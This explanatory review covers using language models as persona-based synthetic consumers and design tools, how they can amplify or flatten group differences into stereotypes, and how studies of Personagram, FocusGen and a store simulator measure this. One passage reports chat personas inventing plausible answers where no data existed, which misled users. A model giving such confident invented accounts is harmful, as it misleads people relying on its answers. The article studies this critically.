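# Inferring product preferences from personas with multimodal language models, and the risk of stereotyping

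## Personas, preferences and stereotypes: the ideas needed

A persona is a short description of a real or invented person that represents a group of users or customers. It usually includes a name, age, occupation and some habits. Product designers have worked with personas since the late 1990s. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have also given them to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and asked the models to answer as the person described or to predict what that person would want. A multimodal model, or vision-language model, takes images as well as text, so it can also answer questions about a photograph of a chair or a supermarket shelf. A model used this way in place of a human shopper or survey respondent is called a synthetic consumer.

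A persona contains two kinds of facts. Demographic attributes, such as age, sex, race, income and household size, place a person in a population group. Behavioural attributes, such as hobbies, purchases and browsing, record what the person does or has done. Both kinds can help predict taste. Groups differ on average in what they buy, and a model that reproduces such a difference is working correctly. But a model can also produce a difference that does not exist or exaggerate a small one, for example by predicting that every pensioner wants the same large-button telephone. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms and simple arithmetic.

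### From designers' personas to silicon samples

*Personas* (Pruitt and Grudin, 2003) traces abstract descriptions of users to marketing. The software designer Alan Cooper brought them into software design with his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper later recalled that after a few interviews he saw three groups of users who differed in their goals, tasks and skills, so he created three personas: Chuck, an analyst who used ready-made templates; Cynthia, who wrote her own templates and passed them to Chuck; and Rob, the IT manager who supported them. None of these distinctions depends on age or sex. In the condensed version of Cooper's rules that Information Today printed, goals define a persona, and the name and personal details serve to make it realistic.

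Early personas included stereotypes for the sake of realism. Pruitt and Grudin report that Cooper would stereotype a character where he thought it made the character more credible, and that he avoided casting strongly against expectation. Their own method, developed at Microsoft, relied more on data. In the largest effort, 22 people spent about two months on six personas, with footnotes linking each character's traits to research reports. Teams then inferred preferences by hand, scoring each proposed feature for each persona from −1 (it annoys or harms her) to +2 (she loves it) and weighting the scores by market share. With weights of 50, 35 and 15, scores of 2, 1 and 1 gave a feature a total of 150 points, while scores of 0, 1 and 2 gave a total of 65.

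Pruitt and Grudin thought the method worked because people readily extrapolate from partial knowledge of someone familiar. Telling a team that 20% of target users have bought a mobile phone has little effect, but if they hear that Sondra has bought one, they start to imagine what she will do with it. The drawback is that something true of only one user in five is now presented as a fact about Sondra.

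Chapman and Milham (2006), in *The Personas' New Clothes*, objected that nobody could say how many people a persona described. They counted at least 21 attributes in one Microsoft persona, a small-business owner named Patrick. If the attributes were independent and each true of half the population, Patrick would represent about 134 people in the United States. Real attributes correlate, so the true number could be far larger, but it is unknown without data on how they combine. Chapman and Milham added that no evidence could refute an admittedly fictional character. One test they proposed was to give a team personas, ask the team how users would behave, and check whether its answers were correct. Studies now run a similar test with a language model in place of the team.

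One use of language models is to write personas. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) in Human-Computer Interaction*, Amin, Salminen and colleagues describe how persona creation moved from interviews and ethnography to statistical methods and then to generated text. They cite a finding that 85.6% of generated personas were American, even though the prompts named no country.

In the other, the model answers as the persona. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) set the standard form for this in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote first-person backstories for participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, using each participant's own replies about race, sex, age, ideology, party, church attendance and so on. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, then completed a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". They called the resulting set of answers a silicon sample, and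 used "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model's patterns of attitude and background match those of human subgroups.

GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% among survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues also compared each simulated voter with the matching human, and the two agreed in 85%, 87% and 89% of cases in those years. Agreement reached 97% among strong partisans in every year, but was only 53% among pure independents in 2020, barely above chance. The backstory given to GPT-3 stated the person's party, which nearly determines how a partisan votes. A shopper's persona seldom includes a fact that predicts their choice of kettle as well, so these figures overstate the accuracy that product research can expect.

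*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a fast and a slow way of drawing silicon samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and both still diverge meaningfully from the human reference samples. Designers have also applied the idea to products. In *Personagram*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) have a multimodal model infer which products a persona would like and show the designer pictures of them.

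### How a persona, a picture and a question become a probability

A language model repeatedly computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Argyle and colleagues give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. If "eat" replaces "come", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". A persona is text placed before the question, and it shifts the probabilities of the answers in the same way.

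In the usual design, one part of a multimodal model cuts an image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers of the same form as the lists that represent words. These lists go into the same sequence as the persona and the question, and the model computes the next word from the whole sequence.

Suppose the persona is a 68-year-old retired teacher who gardens, the picture shows a kettle, and the yes-or-no question is whether she would buy it. The model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.15, with the other 0.40 spread over openings such as "Well". The researcher drops those other openings and rescales: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Argyle and colleagues did much the same with votes, adding the probabilities of different spellings of a candidate's name.

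A researcher can keep the 0.75 as a probability, draw an answer at random so that "yes" comes up three times in four, or always take the likelier answer, which is "yes". A worked example below shows that this choice has large consequences. Some commercial systems do not provide probabilities, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In either case, researchers ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer comes up.

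The figure of 0.75 describes text, so reading it as "three in four people like her would buy the kettle" adds an assumption. The same figure could arise if nearly all such people would make the same choice but the training text left it unclear which one. The figure also depends on things unrelated to kettles. A model may favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. Shuffling the options exposes this answer effect. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) examines four further choices: the model, its temperature (a setting for how often less likely words come out) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling answers on a scale.

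### Three targets that are easy to confuse

A manufacturer deciding how many kettles to make needs to know the average preference of a population. A marketer deciding whether to advertise to older buyers needs to know the group gap, the difference between two groups' average preference for the same product. A shop deciding what to show the next visitor needs to predict that one person's choice. Vendors and researchers often present success at predicting one of these as evidence that a method can predict the others, but it is weak evidence.

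In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) provide measurements relevant to all three. They built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 of the respondent's own attributes: country, nine facts about circumstances such as age and income, and 21 personal values. They had two inexpensive models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 questions about social and political attitudes, then compared each answer with the real respondent's. This comparison makes the design unusually clean, although the questions do not concern products and the answer options always came in the same order, which may have influenced the answers.

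The models' population averages were typically off by 0.44 and 0.50 human standard deviations. To study differences between kinds of people, Suchecki and Florès used regression to estimate the typical human answer for each profile, then measured how far the models' answers moved when the typical answer moved by one point. Gemini's average for life satisfaction was only 0.09 standard deviations too low, but its answers differed between profiles about one and a half times as much as the typical human answers did, an error that checking the average alone would miss.

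Individual people were even harder to predict. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for a profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. These last two figures are better compared with 0.44 than with 1, because the regression, which was fitted to real human answers, reached only 0.44 with individuals. The 31 attributes accounted for just 19% of the variation in people's answers. The persona leaves out much of the information needed to predict what a person will say, and a better model cannot recover it.

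### Forms of stereotyped inference

In *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?*, Turner and Turner (2010) use the psychologist Gordon Allport's definition of a stereotype as an exaggerated belief associated with a category, and they stress that such beliefs can be broadly accurate. A narrower term, "stereotyped inference", is more useful for predictions about products. It means a preference that a model attributes to a person because of their group membership when the supposed difference between groups is false, exaggerated or a poor guide to that person.

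The clearest case of stereotyping is a false gap, where the model predicts that men and women prefer different coffee machines although in reality they choose alike. Such a prediction often sounds reasonable, so only a comparison with human data can reveal the error.

Amplification occurs when a model predicts a larger gap between groups than the real one. The term comes from computer vision, where *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces it to work on recognising situations in pictures. In that field, the predicted gap is compared with the gap in the training data, so a classifier that reproduces a disparity already in its data does not amplify it. For synthetic consumers, the natural comparison is with the gap among real people. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found that classifiers amplify mainly when group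 membership is easier to recognise than the thing they are meant to predict. A persona prompt looks like an extreme case of this, because it states the group and leaves the model to guess the person's tastes.

Flattening means that predicted answers vary less within a group than the answers of its real members. It can occur together with amplification. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the persona left 81% of the variation among humans unexplained. The unexplained variation in Gemini's answers was equal to 26% of total human variation, and in GPT-5-mini's answers to 15%. Yet on whether children should learn obedience, the persona produced differences between synthetic respondents that exceeded the total variation among people by about a fifth. Running GPT-5-mini repeatedly with the same persona restored little of the spread, adding variation equal to 12% of what the persona leaves unexplained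 in humans. Later experiments test caricature and flattening directly.

The remaining form of stereotyping is to judge an individual by a real difference between groups that is only weak evidence about that individual. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the belief that Florida residents are elderly. People over 65 are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, but they make up only about 17% of its residents, so a guess that a given Floridian is elderly will usually be wrong.

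Bordalo and colleagues explain the error with a ratio. A type comes readily to mind for a group when it is frequent there relative to a comparison group:

representativeness = share of the type in the group / share of the type in the comparison group

If 3% of group A and 1% of group B buy a certain gadget, the ratio is 3, and the gadget becomes associated with group A even though 97% of its members do not buy one. On this account, stereotypes exaggerate a "kernel of truth", and a group's stereotype depends on which group it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues were modelling human memory, but language models train on text written by people who think this way. That is some reason, but not proof, to expect the same overweighting in the models.

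Suchecki and Florès found a related pattern, in which their models relied on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was about personal responsibility for the climate, "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's answers. Country mattered more in people's answers. By analogy, mentioning gardening in a persona may influence a model's answer about garden furniture far more strongly than gardening influences real gardeners' answers.

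A system can use group information without stereotyping. People disagree about where helpful personalisation ends and stereotyping begins, most sharply when a system recommends products to people of a specified race or gender.

### A worked example: 60 and 40 per cent

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of people in group A prefer a product, compared with 40% in group B. If a model has learned these figures exactly, its predictions depend on how the researcher turns probabilities into answers.

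| | Group A | Group B | Overall average | Gap | Variance within each group | People predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 0.24 | – |
| Most likely answer for each persona | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points | 0 | 40% |
| Answers drawn at 60% and 40% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 0.24 | 48% |
| Persona ignored, answers drawn at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.25 | 50% |

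Giving each persona its most likely answer widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 100 and removes all variation within them. It is also wrong about 40% of people, namely those in A who do not want the product and those in B who do. The overall average stays correct, so checking only the average would not reveal these errors.

Drawing the answers in proportion to their probabilities corrects the gap and the variation, but it misjudges 48% of individuals instead of 40%. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves a more general result of this kind for classifiers, that one type of amplification cannot be reduced without making the predictions less accurate. A shop that must show each visitor one item therefore has a reason to choose the most probable answer, a rule that a market researcher should avoid. The example shows that a model can produce a grossly amplified gap even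 when its probabilities are correct. Argyle and colleagues applied the same rule when they counted every probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote, but it did little harm there because most voters' probabilities were far from 0.50.

The bottom row is a baseline in which the same model answers the same question without a persona. Its error is 50%, and adding a persona lowers the error in guesses about individuals by at most ten percentage points.

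### Measures of agreement

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose women rate four products 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points higher than men do, and a model predicts gaps of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is 1, although the model has doubled every gap. Rating every product a full point too high would not lower the correlation either. The slope of the model's figures against the human ones does show the doubling, because it is 2 when it should be 1. Suchecki and Florès measured a slope of 2.0 for Gemini on whether most people can be trusted, and of 0.28 on interest in politics, where the model greatly understated the differences between profiles. A correlation also depends on whether it is computed over averages or individual answers, since averages for whole products or profiles are much easier to match.

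The log-odds ratio measures the gap between two shares and is zero when they are equal. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of preferring the product are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in group A and 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 in group B. Their ratio is 2.25, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.81. If a model predicted shares of 80% and 20%, the log-odds ratio would be 2.77, more than three times the true value. The measure gives more weight to differences between rare events. A rise from 1% to 2% gives 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% gives 0.04. The log-odds ratio is infinite when the shares are 100% and 0%, so analysts usually add a small constant to the counts.

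Neither measure looks at a whole set of answers, such as the shares of people choosing each of five ratings. Jensen-Shannon divergence does. Call the human shares P, the model's shares Q and their average M. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

where each sum runs over the answer options. The result is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For humans split 60/40 and a model split 80/20 it is 0.03; for a model that always gives the first answer it is 0.24. Some papers report the square root, which makes the same mismatch look larger (0.49 for the last case). The measure ignores the order of the options. If every human picks 4 out of 5, a model that always picks 5 scores 1, and so does a model that always picks 1.

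All of these figures mean little if the researcher tuned the method on the same data. Testing on held-out data means fitting the method on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Suppose a model overrates 80 products by one point on average. Calibration adjusts its raw scores to fit the human ones, in this case by subtracting a point, and the adjusted scores should then be tested on 20 other products. A table that stored the human ratings of the 80 products would match those ratings perfectly but could not predict the other 20. Suchecki and Florès divided their respondents into five parts and predicted each part from a regression fitted to the other four. A study needs to hold out products to test whether a method extends to new products, and people to test whether it extends to new people.

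Language models add a difficulty because their training text may already include published survey results. Argyle and colleagues had a partial safeguard for the 2020 election, since GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. Agreement with individual respondents was 89% for that election, the highest of the three they studied.

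## A design tool that infers products from census personas

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute and Northwestern University presented Personagram, a tool to help designers turn personas into design features. Designers struggle with this because it is hard to work out the shape of a helmet, for example, from a page about a cheerful retired engineer. With Personagram, a designer chooses a persona, looks at pictures of products the persona might want, picks features from those pictures and combines them into an image of a new product.

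### Where the personas come from

Personagram's 1,000 personas come from a dataset that Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created in *PERSONA* to test whether chatbots can adapt to users with different values. They sampled demographic attributes such as age, income and ancestry from the American Community Survey, for which the US Census Bureau publishes individual responses. GPT-4 discarded about 8.5% of the combinations as inconsistent. The researchers took personality scores from published frequencies, and quirks and mannerisms from a list they had compiled. GPT-4 then filled in open-ended fields such as lifestyle.

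Only the demographic attributes of each persona are therefore based on the census. Behavioural attributes are usually a more promising guide to taste, but here they come from a list or a model rather than from anything a real person did. Stereotypes can enter here, before Personagram runs, for instance if GPT-4 gives older women quiet hobbies more often than older women have them. Castricato and colleagues compared their personas' demographics with census figures and found a close match, but that comparison did not cover hobbies.

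SynthLabs, the company that released the personas, makes a stronger claim for them. Its *Dataset Card for PERSONAS (Synthetic-Personas)* reports a "strong correlation" with real human preferences and offers the data as a possible surrogate for them. In the supporting experiment, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people online, gave each of them one of 20 personas to role-play, and asked which of two answers to a question that persona would prefer. They then compared the participants' choices with those of language models playing the same personas, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-4, kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which is high.

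But participants were told to set their own preferences aside, and they weren't chosen for resembling the persona. If a participant's and a model's answers reflect the same wrong idea of what a 73-year-old Filipino woman likes, the answers will match, and only answers from women like her could expose the mistake. The questions also came from a collection of conversations about opinions and values, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can infer preferences for chairs or helmets.

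### One persona, from wish list to helmet

One persona that Castricato and colleagues print in full is such a woman. She is 73, was born in the Philippines, is married and has retired from a managerial job, with an income of $178,900. She is extremely extraverted and open to new experience, and she likes gardening, reading and the outdoors. The following walk-through applies Personagram's steps to her, but the products and features are invented.

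When the designer clicks a light-bulb button, the tool sends the persona to GPT-4o-mini, a small and fast OpenAI model, with a prompt written by Kim and colleagues. The prompt requires nine physical products for the persona's birthday or Christmas wish list, each from a different category and with a real brand and model name. For every product, the model must also list the attributes it considered and explain its choice. The prompt excludes books, food, music and classes, so the persona's love of reading cannot lead to a book.

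The model can easily infer good secateurs and a reading lamp from her hobbies. That leaves seven categories to fill, and the profile contains few other interests, so the model has to rely on her age, sex, ancestry and income. Suppose it adds a blood-pressure monitor because she is 73 and a rice cooker because she is Filipino. Rice cookers may well be more common in Filipino American homes than in others, in which case the model has picked up a real difference in ownership between groups. But someone who cooks rice every day has probably owned a cooker for decades and has no reason to wish for one.

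Personagram next looks up each product with Google's image search and shows four or five pictures at a time, which the designer can swap or discard. When the designer clicks a puzzle icon on the rice cooker, the tool sends its picture back to GPT-4o-mini and asks for nine aesthetic, nine behavioural and nine contextual features. Aesthetic features describe colour, material and shape. Behavioural features, in this tool, describe how someone uses the product. Contextual features describe what the product conveys about its owner, including its social significance.

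The printed prompt for this step contains the picture but no persona, so the model describes the sort of person who owns a rice cooker. This can introduce a second assumption about a group. The model might return "family gatherings" and "traditional home", although nothing in the woman's profile suggests that she is traditional, and her openness score suggests the opposite.

Finally, the designer, who is working on a helmet for older adults, selects "smooth white shell", "rounded lid" and "traditional home". Personagram puts these phrases into a prompt for Flux, an image generator, which draws a white, rounded, old-fashioned helmet. The helmet looks this way because of the woman's ancestry, even though the prompt no longer mentions it.

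The designer can trace a feature back to its source because the gallery records which personas and products lie behind each image. But this doesn't show whether women similar to the persona want rice cookers, or whether wanting one is relevant to helmet design. On the second question, Kim and colleagues cite a study by Kobayashi and Takeda, in which people's preferences for new products closely matched the colours and materials of their earlier favourites. Those favourites came from online shopping data, whereas Personagram uses favourites guessed by the model.

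### Race and ancestry

After discussions with three professional designers, one of them a co-author, Kim and colleagues merged some of the dataset's attributes and removed others they considered less relevant to early-stage design. The removed attributes include race, religion, political ideology, citizenship, spoken language and health insurance.

Their appendix does not match this account. The filters it lists for designers include household language, citizenship and ancestry. The ancestry options, such as "European/White", "African/African American" and "Asian/Pacific Islander", are racial categories. The wish-list prompt explicitly includes both race and ancestry among the attributes the model should consider when choosing products.

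Kim and colleagues do not print the persona text that went into the prompt, so it is unclear exactly what the model received. They may have deleted the race field and left behind an outdated instruction. The appendix may also differ from the version that designers used, because its age brackets start at 18 but participants worked with personas of children. Deleting the race field would have made little difference, since a model can infer "Asian" from "Filipino" in the ancestry field.

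Comparing wish lists for personas that differ only in ancestry could show how much ancestry affects the model's suggestions. A baseline without a persona would show which products the model suggests for everybody. Kim and colleagues report neither test. They also don't count how often race or ancestry appears among the model's reasons, although their prompt requires reasons for every product.

The closest available evidence, from Castricato and colleagues, is somewhat reassuring. They added a fourth attribute to personas that had three and measured how much GPT-4's choices changed. No single attribute dominated. However, they averaged over 20 questions on general topics, and an attribute with little influence overall can still decide the answer to a question closely related to it. Suchecki and Florès found this pattern with "caring for nature" and the climate. Ancestry could easily have the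 same effect on choices of kitchen appliances.

### What twelve designers made of it

To test the tool, Kim and colleagues recruited 12 professional designers of physical products, with between 2 and 25 years of experience. Each designed a chair for school-aged children and a helmet for older adults, using Personagram for one and a chat system for the other. The researchers varied the order and which tool was used for which product. The chat system had the same personas, language model and image generator as Personagram. Designers could question a persona or ask the model to analyse it, but they had to type everything themselves.

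| | Personagram | Chat system |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions, all designers | 187 clicks | 92 typed queries |
| Images generated, all designers | 141 | 153 |
| Average time on the task | 19.6 minutes | 21.8 minutes |
| Transparency, average rating | 5.33 | 3.92 |
| Results worth the effort, average rating | 6.42 | 5.25 |
| Support for exploring ideas, average rating | 5.00 | 5.08 |

Kim and colleagues interpret the first row as a sign of greater engagement with personas. But a click takes much less effort than a typed question, so the two counts measure different things. Of the 187 clicks, 83 extracted features from a picture, a step that does not involve the persona, and 76 called up products.

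The gain in transparency is the most important result for the tool's purpose. Kim and colleagues estimate it at 1.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.5, so the data fit anything from no improvement to a very large one. They also compared the two systems on 16 rating scales and found two differences with a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about one.

A footwear designer interviewed for the study trusted Personagram because it was "telling me objectively true things about the product", for example that it was sleek or made of metal. That fairly describes the feature-extraction step, but the designer also spoke of "these products that these people are liking", as if the wish lists recorded someone's actual tastes. Kim and colleagues also extend the claim from features to preferences when they report that participants found the inferred product lists objectively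 true.

Another participant distrusted the chat system because its suggestions did not show what all eight-year-old boys like, and because asking the same question ten times would produce ten different answers. Both complaints apply equally to Personagram, which uses the same model. But Personagram's users press a button and see a photograph of a real product, so they are less likely to notice that another attempt might have produced something else.

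Nobody consulted children or older adults about the products, chairs or helmets. Kim and colleagues say reliable ground truth for physical products is often infeasible or too costly to obtain. Other researchers, however, have compared models' choices with real purchases and with people's taste in images.

### Does a design persona need to be accurate?

Kim and colleagues anticipate this criticism. They argue that professional designers use personas as "empathy proxies" to start thinking, and that a tool can serve this purpose without being statistically exact, as long as its personas offer varied and distinct points of view. They add that a persona represents a type of customer, not an individual. They consider chat the more misleading format because it creates the illusion of talking to a particular person.

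The design theorist Don Norman made this argument in *Ad-Hoc Personas & Empathetic Focus* (2004), writing that personas need only be realistic, "not real, not necessarily even accurate". He described a workshop for a publisher of city guides, whose executives invented two couples: young expectant parents with little money, and the wealthier grandparents-to-be. Both couples had to find a crib using the company's guide. The exercise required no data about real grandparents, yet it exposed faults in the guide, and several executives admitted that they, like the older couple, seldom turned to it first.

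Norman's condition, however, was that personas must accurately characterise the user base. His participants also drew on years of experience with their own customers, and he considered a persona's personal details superfluous. Personagram instead derives products from those details, and the designer using it may know nothing about the customer. One Personagram participant had no idea how to approach designing for children until the extracted keywords gave him a sense of their daily life.

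The sources Kim and colleagues cite only partly support their view. Pruitt and Grudin valued personas for engaging a team, but they also presented them as a way to convey research data, which is a reason to care about accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, *How Do Designers and User Experience Professionals Actually Perceive and Use Personas?* (Matthews, Judge and Whittaker, 2012) found that practitioners used personas mainly to communicate and thought them too abstract and misleading to guide design decisions. Chapman and Milham, the method's sharpest critics, exempted from their criticism the use of personas for inspiration "with no claim to validity".

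The defence is sound as long as designers treat the output as a prompt for ideas, but the evidence on whether they do is discouraging. In *You Always Get an Answer*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) built two chat personas, Linda and Mark, from a US survey of 10,260 people about artificial intelligence. They gave 54 participants seven questions to answer by talking to a persona. The survey contained no answer to one question, about AI in social media writing. The persona made up a plausible reply for 28 participants, and 16 of them accepted it. Experience with personas or chatbots made no detectable difference.

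When the system reported that it had no data, 33 of 39 participants correctly answered that the persona had given no information, compared with only 4 of 15 when it did not. Personagram's wish-list prompt rules out such a report. It requires exactly nine products and bans phrases like "I am not able to", presumably to suppress chatty preambles, so the model must name a brand and a model number even when it has no basis for guessing what a persona wants.

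Kaate and colleagues tested a different situation. Their participants were mostly researchers and engineers looking up facts, and a false fact does more damage in that task than in a brainstorm. Kim and colleagues also believe that showing the tool's chain of steps protects against overtrust, since designers can confirm that a feature derives from the persona's lifestyle. But the lifestyle is made up too, and in the interviews the visible steps seem to have increased trust without giving anyone a way to find errors.

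Personagram may also have looked better because it was compared with a chat system. A companion paper, *When Personas Talk to You* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025), compared chat personas with ordinary profile pages. Participants enjoyed the chat more, but they rated the pages as more transparent and completed more of the task correctly with them. Some of Personagram's advantage may therefore come from avoiding chat, in which case a static page of persona facts could have done nearly as well.

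### FocusGen: personas that make the pictures themselves

A more recent tool has the same weakness, but its makers are much more explicit about it. *Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual focus group" of 1,000 personas with census-based demographics and life stories written by a language model. The designer selects a group by age, gender, education or income, writes a brief and adds interview questions, such as which colours and materials would make an ideal bedroom. The model answers as each persona, then generates a matching image and revises it up to five times. Designers cannot filter by race, but the paper's example profile, of Mia, a 29-year-old insurance worker from New Mexico, includes it. As in Personagram, the model can therefore use an attribute that the designer did not select.

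Choi and colleagues state that they have not shown that their personas' tastes represent those of the groups they come from. Nor have they shown that an image suits its own persona better than someone else's. One of their experiments gives reason for doubt. They collected backgrounds and preferences from 27 real people, generated a series of images for each, and had both the person and the matching synthetic persona rank them. The two rankings correlated at only 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size, even though the model had been given these people's preferences and did not have to infer them from demographics.

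Choi and colleagues also measured flattening with CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, which allows the distance between any two to be calculated. Images based on real people's interview answers were on average 0.26 apart, compared with 0.19 for synthetic personas and 0.12 for a generic assistant without a persona. Personas recovered about half of the variety that the generic assistant lacked. They caution that the persona prompts were also much longer and more varied than the generic one, which could account for some of the gain.

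The clearest example of a possible stereotype came when 16 creative professionals tried the tool. Two of them were designing a mascot for a beauty fair, and at first they included personas of only one gender. When they added the other, robots appeared among the mascots. The two designers were delighted and adopted the idea. Nobody knows whether people of that gender like robot mascots more than others do, and the association may come entirely from the model. Choi and colleagues had expected designers' judgement to filter out stereotypes. They concluded that here it had done the opposite, because a stereotyped association can feel like a fresh discovery. They also warn that generated life stories may "launder" stereotypes by turning them into convincing individual biographies.

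Some participants treated the results as evidence about customers, although Choi and colleagues present the tool as a source of ideas. One called the tool a good way to learn how people think without doing user research. Another felt more confident in his own concepts after the personas produced similar ones. But he had made his with a different AI image tool, so the agreement may only reflect tendencies the two models share.

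As safeguards, Choi and colleagues propose a warning whenever a visual idea is strongly tied to one demographic attribute, and a formal audit of the generated life stories for bias. They also describe an inexpensive test of whether the personas capture individual taste, in which people say whether they prefer images made from their own profile or from a stranger's. Similarly, one of the designers who tried Personagram wanted to take the tool to real customers and let them vote on the pictures.

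## Simulated shoppers who look at shelves, compared with real purchases

Researchers can check a simulated shopping trip against shops' purchase records, which they cannot do with a designer's wish list. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) compared the baskets of synthetic consumers with purchase records from the United States, Russia and Taiwan. In a separate experiment, they had models choose one product from a picture of a single shelf, and measured how much each choice depended on the product itself and how much on its letter label or position in the picture.

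Two of the paper's three authors work for Intellicia, a South Korean company that sells synthetic consumers. The experiments run in TwinStore, a store simulator by the third author, Minhyeok Lee of Chung-Ang University. TwinStore extends Parastore, an earlier simulator that Intellicia released (Lee, *TwinStore*, 2026). According to Financial News' *Kakao Ventures Invests in Intellicia, an AI Synthetic-Consumer Technology Startup* (2026), the company has just raised 3.4 billion won and is preparing to test Parastore with the operator of the CU convenience stores. Intellicia's founder and chief executive, Baek Seung-guk, appears to be the paper's second author. Some of the people who concluded that models make "good synthetic shoppers" therefore have a financial interest in that conclusion. To their credit, they also published results that count against it, though mostly in the appendix.

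### The store, the personas and the baselines

The simulated store sells 240 products, eight from each of 30 best-selling categories in The Complete Journey, a set of US records covering 801 households. At the entrance, the model receives a persona, the time, a budget, a map of the shelves and a list of products. It replies with a purpose for the trip and the items it plans to buy. As the shopper walks round, the model sees pictures of up to three shelves, names the product the shopper notices first on each, and rates the shopper's interest in it from 0 to 10. A fixed rule turns the rating into a chance of purchase:

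chance = 0.5 × (interest / 10) × height factor

The height factor is 1 at eye level and 0.55 on the bottom shelf, so a product rated 8 has a 40% chance of ending up in the basket if it is at eye level and a 22% chance if it is on the bottom shelf.

Much of the basket thus comes from a plan the model makes before it sees a shelf, and the packs in the store pictures are drawings with printed names. Kim, Baek and Lee found that simulated shoppers given only images matched households' purchases as closely as those given text. Pictures are therefore a usable input, but this result doesn't show that the model reacts to packaging as people do.

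The first kind of persona contains a household's demographic attributes and its own records of how often it buys each category and which products it usually picks. Before each trip, the simulator samples categories at those rates and suggests them to the model. It might suggest, for instance, that the household needs yogurt and usually buys one of two brands. The model can drop suggestions or add to them.

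The only purchase data in an age-group persona are the average purchase rates of the household's age group. The persona describes income, children, household size and marital status in words. Anything the model gets right about poorer households or families with children must therefore come from what it infers from that description, which makes this persona the better test of stereotyping.

Each simulated shopper ran on a randomly chosen model, either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash or OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and most results are for the three models combined. Besides The Complete Journey, the comparison data were 8 million receipts from the Russian retailer X5, about 120,000 from the Taiwanese grocer Ta-Feng, 3.4 million online orders from Instacart, weekly Walmart sales, and promotion records from 77 US stores.

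Kim, Baek and Lee also built several simpler predictors, which show what the language model adds to information a retailer already has. One replays a real earlier trip by the same household. Another, the "rate list", uses no language model and draws an equally large basket directly from the household's purchase rates. A rule-based shopper walks the same store with the same persona but follows fixed probabilities. For gaps between groups, they trained a regression on 383 households to predict purchases from seven demographic attributes.

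The researchers tuned the simulator on 150 households, then tested it on two other panels of 150, which overlap and together contain 268 different households. Personas used weeks 1 to 39 of a year of records, and the test covered weeks 40 to 53. Lee's earlier report on TwinStore also used 268 test households and the same weeks, so they are probably the same people. If so, the developers had already seen the test data, and the "held-out" results are slightly weaker evidence than usual.

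### Predicting a household's basket

Kim, Baek and Lee calculated the share of a household's later trips that included each category in the simulated basket. The basket's hit rate is the average of those shares. If a basket contains milk, bread and cheese, and the household bought them on 60%, 30% and 10% of its later trips, the hit rate is 0.33.

The synthetic shoppers' hit rate was 0.291, compared with 0.288 for the household's own past trips and 0.307 for the rate list. The prompt already included what the household tends to buy, and passing that information through a language model made the predictions slightly less accurate.

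| Measure | Real purchases | Synthetic shoppers | A method without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, household's own records | 0.288 (past trips) | 0.291 | 0.307 (rate list) |
| Mismatch in category mix (Jensen-Shannon divergence) | 0.009 (past trips) | 0.011 | 0.009 (rate list) |
| Hit rate, next Instacart order | 0.56 (order history) | 0.52 | 0.41 (popular aisles) |
| Group gaps, correlation | 0.52 (past trips) | 0.28 | 0.16 (age-group rates) |
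| Store-brand share, low over high income | 1.16 | 1.10 to 1.12 | 0.96 to 1.00 (rule-based) |
| Russia: trips with alcohol, correlation | – | 0.56 | 0.30 (rule-based) |
| Russia: items per trip, correlation | – | 0.20 | 0.77 (US age pattern) |
| Russia: own-brand share, correlation | – | −0.81 | 0.28 (US age pattern) |
| Taiwan: items per trip, far over near | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.06 (rule-based) |

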